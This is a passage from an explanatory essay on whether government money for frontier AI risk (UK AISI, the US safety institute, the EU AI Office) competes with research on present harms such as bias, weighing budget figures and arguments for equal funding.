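In both hospital examples, staff must notice the problem, switch off the tool and treat patients without it. Researchers could study how quickly nurses spot bad advice, or whether a ward can keep working from paper records. The results would be useful whether a criminal with a powerful model or a careless programmer caused the problem.

The premise that research on present harms builds resilience to catastrophe is weaker for harms that are very fast or hard to reverse. Paper records do not stop an epidemic, and the disease surveillance and vaccines that might stop one have little to do with research on trustworthy AI. A study of bias in recruitment does not make a country much safer from a cyberattack. Some research on present harms does build resilience, but some is worthwhile only because bias is harmful in itself.

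3. Resilience is useful even if no catastrophe happens.

The argument's greatest strength is that people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can support the same project. But they may still disagree about what to buy. OpenAI also wants governments to invest in resilience, mainly meaning AI-assisted defences against cyberattacks and diseases. Its own models could be part of those defences. A minister who funds "resilience" could spend all the money on such products and none on studying why an ordinary AI tool fails in a hospital.

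### Whether the two compete for money

Some people reject the idea of a contest between frontier risk and present harms. Their argument has two premises.

1. The money comes from different budgets.

This is most clearly true in the EU, where the Digital Europe Programme reportedly pays for the AI Office's tender and Horizon Europe pays for research on bias. It's less true in Britain, where UK AISI and UKRI share a parent department. In the United States, the Senate Appropriations Committee uses a single $81.06 billion bill to fund NIST, NSF and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work. A senator who wants more money for the US institute must find it within that total, which could mean taking it from NSF.

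However, the bill also pays for NASA, the Justice Department and the census. The $16 million increase that the Trump administration wants for the institute is 0.02% of the bill's total, and Congress could take it from many other programs without cutting research on bias.

2. The two kinds of research use the same methods.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations. If researchers check 50 independent conversations, the chance that they miss the problem is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With 300 conversations, it falls to about 0.2%. The calculation is the same whether the advice concerns a weapon or a medicine. The signatories of the NIST letter rely on this overlap in methods when they ask for better ways to measure AI systems' abilities, limits and risks.

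Other parts of the work overlap less. Weapons tests need experts with security clearances, and the results may have to stay secret. A study of recruitment software needs records of real applicants and permission to watch recruiters at work. Shared methods can reduce the total cost, but each field still needs its own staff and data.

Shared methods don't guarantee equal attention either. At NIST's first workshop on its planned safety consortium, in November 2023, Oduro asked that every working group consider problems such as bias, because they also arise in model testing and AI-generated content. NIST didn't take up the suggestion, she writes, and it replaced the proposed group on society and technology with one on safety and security, without cutting a budget.

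Advocates on the two sides sometimes work together. The NIST letter had signatories from both. In July 2026, the consumer rights group Public Citizen posted *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), which called for an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and stronger oversight of frontier AI companies. This suggests campaigners can support both causes, but they do not decide how to divide a fixed budget.

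### Looking for a transfer

If present harms had lost money to frontier risk, a budget decision should show it. Four decisions are the most likely candidates.

| Decision | Frontier risk | Present harms | Evidence of a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's new name and remit, February 2025 | No change in budget announced | Bias left the remit | None |
| NSF's grant cancellations, 2025 | No increase linked to them | Researchers lost grants | None |
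| US budget request for 2027 | $16 million more for the institute | Almost no increase for NIST's other AI work, and a deep cut to NSF | Indirect, and Congress has not approved it |
| British Budget, October 2026 | £120 million more for UK AISI | No programme on bias or fairness announced | None |

Renaming UK AISI probably freed little money, because its staff had always had the same priorities, according to a statement by Kyle that the UK Parliament published.

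The American budget request for 2027 comes closest to a transfer from university research to a safety institute, because it would expand frontier testing while shrinking the NSF, the main funder of university computer science. But the NSF cut would be about 300 times the institute's increase, so it cannot be meant to pay for the institute. The money for that increase would come from other sciences within NIST.

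In Britain, a transfer may still happen if ministers protect UK AISI from the coming capital savings and cut UKRI instead.

AI adoption and infrastructure have received much larger increases than AI safety or trustworthy AI. techUK puts the British package of autumn 2026 at more than £700 million, of which UK AISI's £120 million is at most 17%. The rest includes investment in British AI companies, money for chip design, and £30 million to help local authorities and businesses adopt AI. HM Treasury also promised £15 million in prizes for AI that solves everyday problems, starting with health.

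Advocates of AI adoption have also wanted to change UK AISI itself. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti argued in 2025 that the government should have made it an "AI Solutions Institute" that helped organisations use AI. Bhatti works for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data and AI. Ministers chose security instead, putting frontier risk ahead of adoption.

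American priorities show a similar pattern. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House's senior science adviser expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. COSSA complains that Congress is steering NSF away from basic science and towards research with practical uses. It worries about all the subjects that lose priority when AI gains it. Much of the favoured AI research will have nothing to do with harm.

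Saying that both fields lost funding to AI adoption oversimplifies what happened. UK AISI gained a great deal of funding in 2026, while Congress mentioned the same $10 million for the US institute in 2026 as in 2024. Dedicated research on present harms shrank in the United States and has no successor programme in Britain. There is also no evidence that the money for chips or AI in science would otherwise have gone to either field.

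### Would equal sums be fair?

For Britain, equal funding would mean moving about £26 million a year from UK AISI's planned £60 million to programmes such as Responsible AI UK, leaving each side with about £34 million. These figures exclude Safeguarded AI and the new £120 million. The institute would lose 44% of its budget, and the research programmes would have more than four times their current funding.

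One objection is that governments also deal with present harms through enforcement, which doesn't appear in research budgets. If a discrimination regulator with a budget of $400 million spent 1% of it on AI cases, that would be $4 million, roughly what NSF's institute for trustworthy AI receives each year. Including such work would narrow the funding gap.

But a fair count would have to include related spending on both frontier risk and present harms. Intelligence agencies also study AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons, and their spending is usually secret. The European figure for frontier risk includes regulators, namely the AI Office's safety staff, whereas the figure for present harms leaves out national regulators. Enforcement also cannot replace research, because an investigator who suspects that recruitment software discriminates still needs a reliable way to test it.

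Another objection is that testing a frontier model costs more than many university grants, which is true of some grants. The weapons part of the AI Office's tender, a contract to develop tests, is worth €1.8 million, nearly eight times the largest grant from UK AISI's Challenge Fund (at a rough rate of €1.15 to the pound). But the European projects on bias, which are large studies with partners in several countries, were each expected to receive more than that, €3.0 million to €3.5 million.

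Halving the budgets of both a safety institute and a grant programme for trustworthy AI could do much more damage to the institute, because it has high fixed costs. Suppose a government needs £20 million a year for the specialists and secure computers required to test any frontier model. With £10 million, the institute may be unable to finish its most important tests, while a grant programme with the same amount can still pay for 12 projects of £800,000 each.

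Above that minimum, it is better to compare what each side would do with another million pounds. That sum would add less than 2% to UK AISI's planned budget and about 13% to Responsible AI UK's annual funding. Researchers also seem able to use more grant money quickly. The European Commission funded one of the 23 proposals it received for its 2024 topic on digital humanism. By contrast, the AI Office and the US institute have both had trouble recruiting or keeping senior staff.

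Rejected proposals may be weak, and an institute can spend some of any extra money on computing or outside contractors. Funders could settle part of the dispute by publishing how many proposals met their quality standard but received no money. Institutes could publish how many models they could not test, and whether they lacked money, staff or the company's permission.
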